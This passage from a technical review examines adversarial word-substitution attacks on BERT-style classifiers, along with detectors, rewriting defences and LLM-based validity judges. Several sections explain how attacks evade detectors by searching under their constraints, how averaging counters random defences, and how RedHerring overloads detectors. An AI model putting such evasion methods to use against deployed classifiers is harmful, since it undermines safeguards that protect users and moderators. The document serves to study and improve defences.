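| TextFooler | 80.2 / 3.8 | 90.6 / 18.9 | 83.6 / 2.6 | 87.6 / 11.0 |
| BERT-Attack | 72.6 / 4.0 | 86.5 / 12.8 | 87.2 / 3.2 | 86.4 / 13.0 |
| SCPN | 94.5 / 4.1 | 94.6 / 12.6 | – | 93.0 / 13.4 |

Readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected 60.3 percent of altered reviews and 21.4 percent of genuine ones. The detectors did much better on most datasets, but they were trained on thousands of examples of the attack, while the readers had seen none beforehand.

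False alarms are a problem on SST-2, where the TextFooler detector flagged 18.9 percent of the genuine sentences. Suppose one in every hundred sentences sent to a website were adversarial. Out of 10,000 sentences, this detector would flag about 91 of the 100 adversarial ones and about 1,870 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so 95 percent of its alarms would be false. As a test of naturalness, the detector would also reject nearly a fifth of the sentences that critics wrote.

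A detector trained on one attack might be useless against another, so for *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense*, Wang and colleagues trained a general detector on examples from all four attacks and all four datasets. They tested it on three attacks it hadn't seen: TextBugger (which mostly misspells words), the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, and the sentence-level attack by Zhao, Dua and Singh. Each test used 500 adversarial and 500 normal texts.

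The general detector caught between 71 and 92 percent of the examples from the new attacks. It outperformed the attack-specific detectors in most tests where both were available. Judging from the published accuracy figures, it flagged between 1 and 9 percent of genuine sentences on SST-2, depending on the sample, and about 13 percent on MNLI.

This is a good result, but the new attacks were similar to the old ones. The genetic attack takes its words from the same counter-fitted vectors as TextFooler, and TextBugger produces much the same kind of typo as DeepWordBug. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks at the same level produce similar-looking text, and that the remaining differences limit the detector.

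Some attacks are much easier to detect than others. A detector trained on 100 adversarial examples reached 95.0 percent accuracy against DeepWordBug but only 74.6 percent against TextFooler, and its accuracy against TextFooler kept rising markedly until it had about 4,000 examples. Wang and colleagues think this is because DeepWordBug's misspellings create strings that are new to the detector, which it easily learns to recognize, while a badly chosen synonym from TextFooler can be detected only from the meaning or grammar.

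### Success rates under the new condition

Wang and colleagues then required every adversarial example to satisfy

Score(x′) < 0.5

in addition to the attack's own constraints. The exact threshold hardly matters. When they plotted the general detector's scores for 1,000 texts, nearly all of them were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

The table shows how often each attack fooled BERT. The first row for each attack gives the success rate the first paper reports without the new condition. The later paper's figures for these rows differ by at most 0.3 points.

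| Attack | Condition | MR | SST-2 | IMDB | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | None | 82.2% | 78.3% | 74.2% | 76.8% |
| DeepWordBug | Attack-specific detector | 8.5% | 2.8% | 23.2% | 25.2% |
| DeepWordBug | General detector | 8.9% | 2.3% | 28.6% | 33.5% |
| TextFooler | None | 80.5% | 61.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| TextFooler | Attack-specific detector | 35.2% | 31.4% | 40.4% | 38.3% |
| TextFooler | General detector | 39.8% | 35.9% | 41.9% | 45.4% |
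| BERT-Attack | None | 84.7% | 87.2% | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| BERT-Attack | Attack-specific detector | 13.9% | 11.5% | 18.9% | 15.2% |
| BERT-Attack | General detector | 15.4% | 11.7% | 18.2% | 20.5% |

RoBERTa and ELECTRA gave similar results on MR. With the attack-specific detectors, success rates against RoBERTa fell from 67.6 to 36.3 percent for TextFooler, from 73.7 to 17.4 percent for BERT-Attack, and from 83.8 to 10.4 percent for DeepWordBug. Against ELECTRA, they fell from 63.6 to 33.6 percent for TextFooler, from 70.8 to 14.2 percent for BERT-Attack, and from 79.4 to 7.9 percent for DeepWordBug. Success rates with the general detector were within about a percentage point of these.

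The attacks had to satisfy the detector while they searched, so when it rejected one sentence they could try another. This helped TextFooler a great deal. On MR, the detector trained for TextFooler missed about 20 percent of the attack's ordinary examples. If Wang and colleagues had discarded the flagged examples afterwards, the success rate would have fallen to about 16 percent (20 percent of 80.5). With the detector inside the search, it was 35.2 percent. On IMDB, the same rough calculation gives 14 percent, compared with an actual rate of 40.4 percent. BERT-Attack benefited much less, and not at all on MR.

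So TextFooler often found a second sentence that fooled both BERT and the detector. Some of these sentences may have been more natural than the ones they replaced, but others may just have had oddities that the detector missed.

### Is a detectable sentence an unnatural one?

Wang and colleagues conclude that pre-trained language models are more robust than earlier papers claimed, because most of the examples that fool them are "non-natural and detectable". But their experiments measured only whether the examples were detectable. The detector was trained to tell whether a program had altered a sentence, not whether the sentence reads naturally, so it can use any trace that an attack leaves, including ones that no reader would notice or mind.

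Some of the scores match a reader's likely judgment. One genuine review says the director Sam Raimi and his team "couldn't have done any better" in bringing Spider-Man to the screen. An attack changed "better" to "best", and the general detector gave the result an anomaly score of 97.6 percent. The other checks missed the mistake. Only one word in twenty had changed, the similarity score was 85.2 percent, and the grammar checker found no new errors.

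But a few examples can't show how often the scores agree with people, and neither paper reports asking readers to rate the sentences. To show that undetected examples are more natural, Wang and colleagues plotted the detector's vectors for 200 undetected TextFooler sentences and 200 genuine ones, and found the two groups close together. This argument is nearly circular, because the detector bases its score on these vectors, and we would expect sentences it classifies as genuine to have vectors similar to those of genuine sentences.

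A spelling mistake is a weak reason to say that a sentence wouldn't occur in reality, but on MR and SST-2, DeepWordBug lost more of its successes to the detector than either of the other attacks. Typos are common in real reviews, certainly more common than phrases like TextFooler's "the esprit of a fella". In the survey by Tonni and colleagues, readers on average leaned towards thinking that a person had written the misspelled sentences. The detector gave a score of 99.2 percent to DeepWordBug's version of the sentence about the man and his work, which contained "sptrit" and the odd typo "moviMe".

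Detectors also catch sentences that people have judged acceptable. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, tested seven detectors on four attacks, including TFAdjusted, the version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues made stricter until people agreed that its changes kept the meaning. The new detector in the paper, also called RTD-Guard, needs no adversarial examples for training. It relies on ELECTRA, which learned in pre-training to recognise words that another network had swapped into a sentence. RTD-Guard hides the five words or pieces of words that ELECTRA finds most suspicious, and measures how much this changes the classifier's confidence in its original answer, c:

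S = (F_c(x) − F_c(x with five pieces hidden))².

It raises an alarm if S is above 0.09, which means a change in confidence of more than 0.3.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about a phishing email sent to the police. The classifier had correctly labeled the original as science and technology, but it labeled the altered version as world news with 54 percent confidence. After RTD-Guard hid the suspicious words, the classifier again chose science and technology, with 96 percent confidence.

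Zhu and colleagues measured how often a detector scores a random altered text higher than a random genuine one. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. On TFAdjusted's texts, RTD-Guard reached 96.5 to 98.9 percent across AG News, IMDB and Yelp, while GPT-2 perplexity reached only 63 to 69 percent. When Morris and colleagues asked people to tell TFAdjusted's sentences from real ones on MR, people were right 58.8 percent of the time. The datasets and measures differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap between RTD-Guard and people.

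Zhu and colleagues attribute their results to the "contextual unnaturalness" of the altered words, which is probably part of the reason, since ELECTRA chooses which words to hide. But the final score depends on the classifier. An attack usually stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the altered sentence just past the classifier's decision boundary, so hiding a few words is enough to change the prediction. A sentence can be this close to the boundary and still read perfectly well.

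The drop in success rates shows that a detector can help protect a classifier, at least until attackers adapt. It is weaker evidence that the classifier itself is robust, because BERT still misclassifies the rejected sentences, and a person could have written some of them. Even with the detector in place, TextFooler fooled BERT on at least about a third of inputs, and other attacks may succeed where it failed.

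### Natural sentences that have lost their meaning

The detector can also accept a sentence that should not count as an adversarial example. SCPN turned a positive review into "There's rarely a film of a man and his job", which no longer praises the movie, so the classifier's negative label isn't clearly wrong. The sentence's anomaly score is still only 0.4 percent, almost the same as the original review's 0.3 percent.

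A better detector of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem. The score depends only on the altered sentence, and you can't tell from "There's rarely a film of a man and his job" what the original reviewer thought. The attack's other constraints have to preserve the meaning, and Wang and colleagues left those mostly unchanged. In the later paper, they added a minimum similarity of 0.4 for SCPN because SCPN sometimes changed the meaning greatly. This lowered SCPN's success rate so much that they didn't test it with the anomaly condition.

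A detector could increase the share of invalid examples among the remaining successes. It would probably reject TextFooler's "recompense with some wondrous acting", which is still praise, but accept BAE's "rewarded with some bad acting", which turns the praise into criticism. TextFooler's 35.2 percent on MR therefore doesn't estimate how often BERT fails on realistic text, because it may include fluent sentences that BERT labelled correctly and it leaves out some clumsy or misspelled sentences that BERT got wrong.

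### Choosing training data

Wang and colleagues also used the detector to choose extra training data. They replaced 30 percent of the words in a training sentence with random synonyms and repeated this until the detector flagged the result as an anomaly. They kept the flagged version because they expected it to add more variety.

On MR, BERT's accuracy on ordinary test sentences was 86.4 percent when trained with no extra data, 87.1 percent with random replacements added and 88.3 percent with the flagged sentences added. The corresponding figures were 88.3, 89.1 and 89.5 percent for RoBERTa, and 90.1, 90.2 and 90.4 percent for ELECTRA. These are averages of three training runs, but the test set has only about 1,000 sentences, so BERT's gain from using flagged sentences instead of random replacements is about twelve sentences, and the other two gains are smaller. If the gain is real, it suggests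 that many of the flagged sentences still deserved their original labels, since training on wrong labels would tend to lower accuracy.

### Rewriting suspicious texts

Blocking every text that the detector flags would also block genuine texts. Wang and colleagues instead rewrite flagged texts at random, hoping to undo the attack. The system in the first paper picks three of six kinds of rewriting, applies each to the text, and averages the classifier's outputs. It might translate the text into another language and back, change the tense, insert adverbs or swap words for synonyms. Texts that the detector accepts go straight to the classifier.

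The rewrites don't have to be good sentences. One published example changes "You wonder why enough wasn't just a music video" to "You doubt why full wasn't only a music video". Wang and colleagues also trained the classifier on rewritten texts to help it classify them correctly.

The table shows BERT's accuracy before and after adding the defence. The attacks could query the whole system, including the detector and the rewriting step, until they succeeded or ran out of attempts.

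| Dataset | No attack | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | SCPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.4% → 87.0% | 16.3% → 57.5% | 16.7% → 66.8% | 13.3% → 61.5% | 64.2% → 74.3% |
| SST-2 | 92.6% → 92.6% | 19.7% → 62.3% | 36.2% → 73.3% | 12.8% → 65.2% | 70.8% → 81.5% |
| IMDB | 92.4% → 92.5% | 24.3% → 81.4% | 12.4% → 90.3% | 11.8% → 85.9% | – |
| MNLI | 84.0% → 84.0% | 18.7% → 70.3% | 11.3% → 69.2% | 9.5% → 65.4% | 66.9% → 75.0% |

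The detector here protects accuracy on ordinary text. When the system rewrote every input instead of only the flagged ones, accuracy under attack rose by another 5 to 7 points, but accuracy without an attack fell by 1 to 3 points.

The version in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense* uses the general detector and only one kind of rewriting, which replaces a quarter of the words with random synonyms. It did almost as well, with 66.2 percent accuracy on MR under TextFooler. It also helped against attacks the detector hadn't seen, raising accuracy on MR under the genetic attack from 22.3 to 68.4 percent. On MNLI, it lowered accuracy on ordinary text from 84.0 to 82.7 percent.

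Wang and colleagues chose synonym replacement after an experiment that shows that testing a defence on ready-made adversarial examples can be misleading. When they translated ready-made TextFooler examples from SST-2 into another language and back, BERT's accuracy on them rose from 36.2 to 76.6 percent, the best result of any rewriting method. But when TextFooler could query a system that translated every input this way, accuracy was 36.0 percent, no better than without the defence. Against BERT-Attack, accuracy with translation was 54.1 percent on ready-made examples and 8.5 percent when the attack could query the system. Random synonym replacement worked better than translation when the attack could query it, because the random changes gave the attack misleading feedback about which words mattered.

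An attacker who knows about the random rewriting can try to average it out. Wang and colleagues tested this by having the attack randomly rewrite each candidate sentence five times and use the classifier's average score. This lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 points. With TextFooler, accuracy fell from 66.2 to 60.1 percent on MR and from 89.2 to 87.3 percent on IMDB, and with BERT-Attack, from 60.5 to 53.1 percent on MR. Averaging defeats many random defences for images because it reveals which way to adjust each pixel. Wang and colleagues argue that it helps less with text, where an attack can only try one combination of words after another and may find few that survive the rewriting.

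Five rewrites may also be too few to remove much of the randomness. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) describes a related defence that adds random noise inside the classifier. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who repeats each query could, on average, recover about the same word importances as without the noise.

A more serious limitation of the averaging attack is that it is not designed to evade the detector. The system does not rewrite sentences with an anomaly score below 0.5, and the paper's other results show that TextFooler can often find a sentence that scores below this threshold and still fools the classifier. On IMDB, TextFooler succeeded 41.9 percent of the time when limited to such sentences, against a classifier that had been right on 92.4 percent of reviews. An attacker who could see the anomaly score might therefore reduce the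 defended system's accuracy to about 54 percent, far below the 87.3 percent that remained after the averaging attack. On MR, the same estimate gives 52 percent instead of 60.1. The real accuracies might be higher, because the defended classifier had extra training on rewritten texts. Neither paper tested attacks that use the classifier's internal gradients.

### An attack on the detectors themselves

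An attacker may also want a detector to raise too many alarms. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) considers a website where human moderators review every text a detector flags. If the detector keeps flagging texts that the classifier labelled correctly, the moderators waste time and may stop trusting the detector. RedHerring alters texts to trigger the detector while keeping the classifier's answer correct.

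Rusert tested RedHerring on three detectors, though not on those of Wang and colleagues. WDR measures how the classifier's confidence changes when it removes words, FGWS does the same when it replaces rare words, and UAPAD checks whether a small disturbance changes the classifier's label. RedHerring lowered detection accuracy by an average of 39 points for WDR and UAPAD and 62 points for FGWS, while the classifiers' accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points. Detection accuracy fell by an average of more than 50 points on short movie-review sentences and 37 points on news items and IMDB reviews.

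Whether these alarms are false depends on the detector's purpose. RedHerring alters the texts, so a detector that flags them has correctly detected a change. Rusert counts the alarms as errors because the changes did not fool the classifier.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Rusert compared the detectors' verdicts with people's. Three annotators saw each text with the classifier's label and the detector's verdict, then decided whether an attack was taking place. Their majority vote agreed with the detector on 87 percent of unaltered texts, 67 percent of texts altered by PWWS and 41 percent of texts altered by RedHerring, with 40 texts in each group. A wrong label from the classifier may have helped the annotators recognize some of the PWWS attacks, so these figures don't measure naturalness alone, but the annotators still disagreed with the detector on about a third of the PWWS texts.

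Rusert partly fixed this by checking the classifier's confidence before accepting an alarm, since ordinary attacks tend to leave the classifier unsure and RedHerring doesn't. On AG News, the check raised FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9 to 82.6 percent, but lowered its accuracy on PWWS texts from 96.8 to 88.9 percent. Retraining was much less effective. After Rusert trained WDR on RedHerring's movie-review sentences and ran the attack again, WDR's accuracy was between 12 and 16 percent, up from between 3 and 11 percent.

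## Can a language model judge whether the meaning survived?

A detector that reads only the altered sentence can't detect a change in meaning, but a large language model can compare the sentence with the original and judge whether the meaning has changed. Zhou and colleagues tried GPT-4 for this, then trained a much smaller model to imitate it and used the small model to filter out bad adversarial examples. The number of successful attacks that remained depended heavily on whether the filter ran during the attack's search or after it.

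### What people and GPT-4 rejected

In a pilot study of five attacks, people and GPT-4 each judged whether the altered texts kept their original meaning. The researchers then recalculated the attacks' success rates, counting rejected texts as failures.

| Attack | Success rate | Accepted by people | Accepted by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
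| Faster genetic attack | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |

Yoo and Qi built A2T, an attack with strict checks, for adversarial training. People accepted more than half of its successful examples, but fewer than one in five of TextFooler's. The usual similarity measures did not reflect these differences. Every attack had an average BERTScore between 94.7 and 96.0 percent, and TextFooler had the highest.

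The human judges were five of the paper's authors, so they were not neutral, and the paper doesn't say how many texts they judged. Even so, they were more lenient towards TextFooler than Hauser and colleagues were; that team estimated that about 4 percent of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid. The BAE result again applies to the version in the TextAttack library.

### A small model that imitates GPT-4

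GPT-4 is too slow and expensive to check every candidate sentence in an attack, so Zhou and colleagues used it to produce training data. They attacked BERT with TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack on 15,300 texts from five datasets and obtained 13,797 examples that fooled it. Nearly four in five were short movie-review sentences from MR and SST-2.

The researchers gave GPT-4 the original and altered texts for each example, with the changed words marked. GPT-4 wrote a brief analysis, then scored the pair from 1 (completely different meaning) to 5 (identical meaning). Its instructions allowed minor grammatical errors. The researchers then trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, on about 12,000 of these examples. The trained model, AVLLM, also explains the difference before giving a score.

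| Score | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "achieves its main strategic objective" | "perceives its cardinal political objective" |
| 2 | "it's also full of sharp, smart satire" | "it's too full of sharp, impertinent irony" |
| 3 | "far more witty than it is wise" | "not more funny than it is wise" |
| 4 | "does a solid job" | "does a solid labor" |
| 5 | "true star" | "unfeigned star" |

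The example that scored 3 is worrying because 3 was the pass mark in the main comparison. The original describes a film as more witty than wise, while the altered version describes it as not more funny than wise.

AVLLM gave exactly the same score as people 86 percent of the time and was within one point 99 percent of the time. For GPT-4, the figures were 72 and 99 percent. AVLLM had more exact matches with people than GPT-4 did, even though it had learned from GPT-4's scores. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to AVLLM's specialised training.

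Agreement within one point is a weak test here, because most of the scores are low. On MR, AVLLM gave 83 percent of TextFooler's successes a 1 or a 2, so a judge who gave every text a 2 without reading it would have been within one point of AVLLM at least 83 percent of the time. Scores one point apart can also lead to opposite verdicts, because a 2 fails and a 3 passes.

### Filtering finished attacks or filtering the search

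The revised success rate counts only the examples that score high enough. If S is the set of altered texts that fooled the classifier F, C(x′, x) is the score and ε is the pass mark, then

revised success rate = |{x′ ∈ S : C(x′, x) ≥ ε}| / |{(x, y) : F(x) = y}|.

The denominator is the same as in the ordinary success rate.

Zhou and colleagues first applied this formula to finished attacks. In a second experiment, they put AVLLM inside the attacks, which could then use only candidates that reached the pass mark. The table shows the results for BERT on MR.

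| Attack | No filter | Finished attacks filtered, pass mark 3 | Search filtered, pass mark 3 | Search filtered, pass mark 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 71.8% | 19.6% | 52.0% | 34.0% |
| PWWS | 79.8% | 18.4% | 45.0% | 18.0% |
| TextFooler | 93.9% | 16.0% | 58.0% | 24.0% |
| BAE | 96.3% | 4.9% | 54.0% | 22.0% |

BAE's revised success rate was 4.9 percent when AVLLM filtered the finished attacks and 54.0 percent when it filtered during the search. The success rates without a filter were slightly lower in the second experiment (BAE's was 95.0 percent), but this hardly affects the comparison.

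As with the trained detector, when a filter inside the search rejects a candidate, BAE tries another. When AVLLM filtered finished attacks, BAE had already stopped searching, so an attack with a low score counted as a failure even if BAE could have found a better sentence.

For example, one Yelp review began "Nice atmosphere. Cheeseburger was not all that". BAE normally changed the first sentence to "Nice too", which no longer mentions the atmosphere. With the filter inside the search, BAE changed it to "Great atmosphere" instead.

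The 4.9 percent therefore describes the sentences BAE normally produces. The 54.0 percent is more informative about BERT, because it shows how often a search could find an acceptable sentence that BERT got wrong. The ranking of attacks also depends on when AVLLM is applied. BAE came last when AVLLM filtered finished attacks but beat both A2T and PWWS when AVLLM filtered the search.

However, AVLLM may have misjudged some of the sentences behind the 54.0 percent, since a search tends to find the weaknesses of any check. AVLLM's output is also partly random, so the same pair of texts can get a 2 one time and a 3 another, which gives the attack more chances to pass by luck.

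The results on IMDB suggest that such noise matters. With AVLLM in the search, BAE succeeded on 47.9 percent of reviews at a pass mark of 3 but on 57.5 percent at a pass mark of 4. The higher mark leaves fewer sentences to choose from, so it shouldn't normally raise the success rate.

### Strict similarity thresholds lose valid attacks

TFAdjusted also applied its checks during the search, but its similarity thresholds were much stricter, and it succeeded on only 10.6 percent of MR sentences. Zhou and colleagues tested whether such thresholds exclude good sentences as well as bad ones. They ran A2T, BAE, PWWS and TextFooler with different rules and had GPT-4 judge the results. The table shows the averages for the four attacks on MR.

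| Rule added to the search | Success rate | Success rate after GPT-4's check | Share of successes GPT-4 accepted | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 25.6% | 30% | 2.9 |
| Sentence similarity at least 0.90 | 25.6% | 12.9% | 50% | 3.4 |
| Sentence similarity at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 74% | 7.3 |
| BERTScore at least 0.95 | 22.9% | 9.1% | 40% | 8.1 |
| AVLLM score at least 2 | 74.1% | 27.1% | 37% | 26.7 |
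| AVLLM score at least 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% | 72% | 34.1 |
| AVLLM score at least 4 | 24.5% | 19.8% | 81% | 64.9 |

The sentence similarity scores come from the Universal Sentence Encoder. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, GPT-4 accepted 74 percent of the successful attacks, about the same share as with an AVLLM pass mark of 3. But counting only the attacks GPT-4 accepted, the success rate was far higher with AVLLM, at 37.8 percent, than with the similarity threshold, at 3.5 percent. On SST-2, the rates were 42.5 and 6.4 percent.

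The strict threshold removes bad examples, but it also removes most of the good ones. A low success rate under such a threshold doesn't show that BERT can withstand careful attacks, because the encoder may have rejected most of the sentences that would have fooled BERT without changing the meaning.

This comparison is circular because GPT-4 judged the texts that AVLLM selected, and AVLLM had learned from GPT-4's scores. The similarity threshold did not have that advantage. If GPT-4 is too lenient about some kind of change, AVLLM has probably learned the same leniency, and GPT-4's final check won't reveal it. Zhou and colleagues report no human ratings of the texts that the filtered searches produced, and 37.8 percent is probably too high an estimate of what people would accept.

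The case against the strict threshold doesn't depend on AVLLM, though. With no extra rule, GPT-4 accepted successful attacks on 25.6 percent of the sentences, and adding the 0.95 threshold cut this to 3.5 percent. Both results still rely on GPT-4, but its verdicts on unfiltered attacks were close to the human judges' verdicts in the pilot.

Checking with AVLLM is slow. With a pass mark of 3, each success took 34 seconds on average, about twelve times as long as without the check.

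### The same meaning or the same label?

People in the pilot accepted only 18 percent of TextFooler's successes as keeping the original meaning, yet readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave 86 percent of TextFooler's altered reviews their original label. The studies used different texts and readers, but the gap comes mainly from the difference between judging the whole meaning and judging only the label.

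A reader can often tell whether a review is positive from the words the attack didn't change. "Perceives its cardinal political objective" got the lowest possible score for meaning, but it contains no criticism, and a reader who had to choose might well call it positive.

Zhou and colleagues define a valid example as one whose correct label is unchanged, but their scores measure whether the whole meaning is unchanged. Their revised success rates therefore exclude many texts that are valid by that definition.

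Most of TextFooler's successes on short reviews are probably classifier errors, though few of the sentences are faithful rewrites. BAE does badly on both tests, so the classifier may have been right in many of BAE's successes.

### GPT-4o's verdict on a newer attack

Researchers still invent attacks on BERT, and some now use a language model to check the results. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that uses only the classifier's label and a limited number of queries. The attack replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, then uses the remaining queries to search for a version that is more fluent and more similar to the original.

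LBA fooled BERT on 90.7 percent of the MR sentences, using at most 50 queries for each. Guo and colleagues then prompted GPT-4o to label the altered texts and report whether it fully understood them, which they treat as a sign of fluency. The table shows the results for the smallest query limit on each dataset.

| Dataset | GPT-4o's accuracy on original texts | GPT-4o gave LBA's text the original label | GPT-4o "fully understood" LBA's text |
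|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
| AG News | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

LBA did better on both measures than the four other label-only attacks, but GPT-4o fully understood only 38.0 percent of LBA's MR texts. If we count only those texts as successes, LBA's success rate on MR falls from 90.7 to about 34 percent.

The AG News results show that a correct label can reveal little about a text's quality. GPT-4o labelled the altered news items almost as accurately as the originals, but fully understood fewer than one in six. However, Guo and colleagues don't report how many of the originals it fully understood. Some may have been hard to follow before the attack, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty LBA caused.

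The published examples vary in quality. LBA changed "the best espionage picture to come out in weeks" to "the preferable espionage picture", which is awkward but still favourable. In a restaurant review that the paper presents as an example of superior fluency, LBA changed "top notch and prompt" service to "top buttocks and expeditious".

Another weakness of using GPT-4o's labels to test validity is that the same kind of attack can fool GPT-4o. When Guo and colleagues attacked a version of GPT-4o directly, they succeeded on 71.7 percent of MR sentences. If GPT-4o gives an altered review a new label, the attack may have changed the opinion in the review, or GPT-4o may have made the same mistake as BERT.

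A human check gave similar results. Ten volunteers labelled 50 of LBA's texts from each of two datasets, and they gave the original label 70.4 percent of the time on MR and 90.6 percent on IMDB. These texts were made with a somewhat higher query limit. Like several earlier checks, this one has no human results for the original texts.

Some researchers ask a language model to judge only fluency. *SentAttack* (2026), an attack on search systems, has the model rate fluency from 1 to 5, with instructions to ignore the text's meaning. A high rating therefore can't show that an example is valid.

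### How well do judges notice small edits?

Newer models usually detect edits that reverse an opinion, but often miss subtler changes. For *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) needed reviews that differed in one feature, such as whether they contained a negation, but otherwise meant the same. Klein had two language models, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-120b, check the edited reviews. To test the models, Klein took edits that both had accepted, planted a known error in each and had the models check them again. The table shows how often they still accepted the edits, with 50 edits in each row.

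| Planted error | Qwen accepted | gpt-oss accepted | Both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 98% | 86% |
| Opinion reversed | 8% | 14% | 6% |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 18% | 68% | 16% |
| Words garbled | 12% | 32% | 10% |
| Minor fact changed | 76% | 88% | 70% |

The rates in the last row are high partly because Klein's rules allowed minor changes in meaning. The results for strength are more troubling, because many word-level attacks replace a word with a milder or stronger one, and gpt-oss accepted about two thirds of such changes.

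Klein also compared model judges with people on 529 pairs of restaurant reviews. Crowd workers had labelled the opinions about food and service in each review. gpt-oss agreed with the majority of workers 92 percent of the time about whether these opinions were the same in both versions. A single worker agreed with the majority about as often, and an older Qwen model did so 77 to 84 percent of the time.

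Requiring both judges to accept an edit raised the share of accepted edits that were correct from 83 to 94 percent, but it also discarded half of the correct edits. A strict panel of language models can therefore reject many correct edits, as a strict similarity threshold can.

Changes in strength also caused problems in a study of scientific claims. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits that made a claim stronger than its evidence supported, for instance by deleting "may" from a statement that a method may improve performance. Three people, rather than a model, decided which edits had this effect, because using a model would have meant testing models against models.

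Seven language models scored the claims before and after editing. Their verdicts stayed the same 94.5 percent of the time when an edit changed only the style or layout. When an edit overstated the claim, their verdicts changed only 31.9 percent of the time, and just 21 percent when the edit removed a cautious word such as "may". This task was harder than AVLLM's because the judges scored each claim separately, without the changed words marked. Still, the results show that a judge can give very consistent answers and miss most of the changes that matter.

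The meaning of a numerical threshold also depends on the judge. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to score the similarity of two texts from 0 to 100. When the texts were a single sentence and the same sentence with "not" inserted, GPT-4o gave an average score of 18 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 52.

In documents of 15 to 19 sentences with one sentence negated, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90 points to 99 percent of the pairs, while GPT-4o did so for 16 percent. The share of these changes that a threshold of 90 would let through therefore depends heavily on the judge. Scores also varied with how the prompt described the scale. For documents with a negated sentence, the average score from Gemma 4, another of the seven models, ranged from 64 to 91 across these descriptions.

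Judges may do better with a narrower question. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how language models cope with altered questions, a language model and people agreed 94 percent of the time on whether an altered question could still be reliably answered in the same way. But few alterations spoiled a question, so a judge that approved everything would also have agreed with people most of the time.

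Cohen's kappa is a better measure for such cases. It is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) reports kappa for a judge that decides whether two versions of a user's question mean the same thing. On a sample of 150 examples, the judge's kappa was 0.68 with one human annotator and 0.64 with the other, which is good but far from perfect.

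The compute required still affects when researchers can use such a judge. Sharma and colleagues tested some attacks that change a question word by word and try thousands of candidates. For these, they used a sentence similarity score that takes little compute during the search, and the language model only at the end. The attacks that rewrote whole questions used a language model throughout. On open models, the word-by-word attacks succeeded at most 27 percent of the time, while the best rewriting attack reached 61 percent. Part of that gap may come from the timing of the check, since the word-by-word attacks could not replace a question that the judge rejected.

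## Can people or generative models write natural sentences that still fool a classifier?

Strict checks stop most word-swapping attacks. This may be because natural sentences that fool a classifier are rare, or because the attack programs are bad at finding them. A person or a language model that writes well might find some that the programs miss.

### People playing by the programs' rules

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues had 43 crowd workers try to fool a RoBERTa classifier that correctly labelled 93.8 percent of IMDB reviews. The workers could replace individual words but not add or delete any, and they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each round of edits, they saw how the classifier's confidence had changed, and highlights showed which words affected it most.

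The workers fooled the classifier on 86 percent of reviews in a practice round where they could ignore the meaning, and on 48.8 percent of 170 reviews under the strict rules. Some researchers with experience in language processing tried the same task and did worse.

The study then ran four programs on the same 170 reviews. Other people rated the sentiment and naturalness of the results from 1 to 5, and most texts received three or four ratings. The last three columns of the table cover only the texts that fooled the classifier and kept their sentiment.

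| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Successes that kept the sentiment | Average fall in naturalness | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 7.5% | 10.9 |
| Faster genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 6.9% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 4.0% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 8.4% | 515 |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 5.4% | 140,956 |

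The workers did worst on validity. Raters disagreed with the original label for 42 percent of the reviews that fooled the classifier, but for only 10 percent of those that didn't. The workers followed the same rules in both cases, so this is probably the same selection effect that favours invalid examples in automatic attacks. Only about 28 percent of the reviews (58 percent of 48.8 percent) had a version that fooled RoBERTa and kept the original sentiment.

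The workers could use any word they knew, yet their successful reviews were not rated significantly more natural than those of any of the four programs. So some of the clumsiness in the programs' output probably comes from the rule that every change must replace one word with one other word, rather than from the programs themselves. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues suggest that researchers should let attackers change whole phrases.

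The comparison is rough, though. Fewer than 50 of the workers' reviews both fooled the classifier and kept their sentiment, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. All the reviews were also in lower case and lacked apostrophes, so even the genuine ones looked a little odd. The genetic attack's reviews scored slightly higher for naturalness than the originals, which is probably noise.

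The programs also look much better here than Hauser and colleagues' estimates of validity suggest. TextFooler found a version that fooled RoBERTa and kept the original sentiment for about 92 percent of the reviews, and PSO did so for about 82 percent. But Hauser and colleagues used the stricter sense of validity, while these raters only had to recognise the sentiment of a long review.

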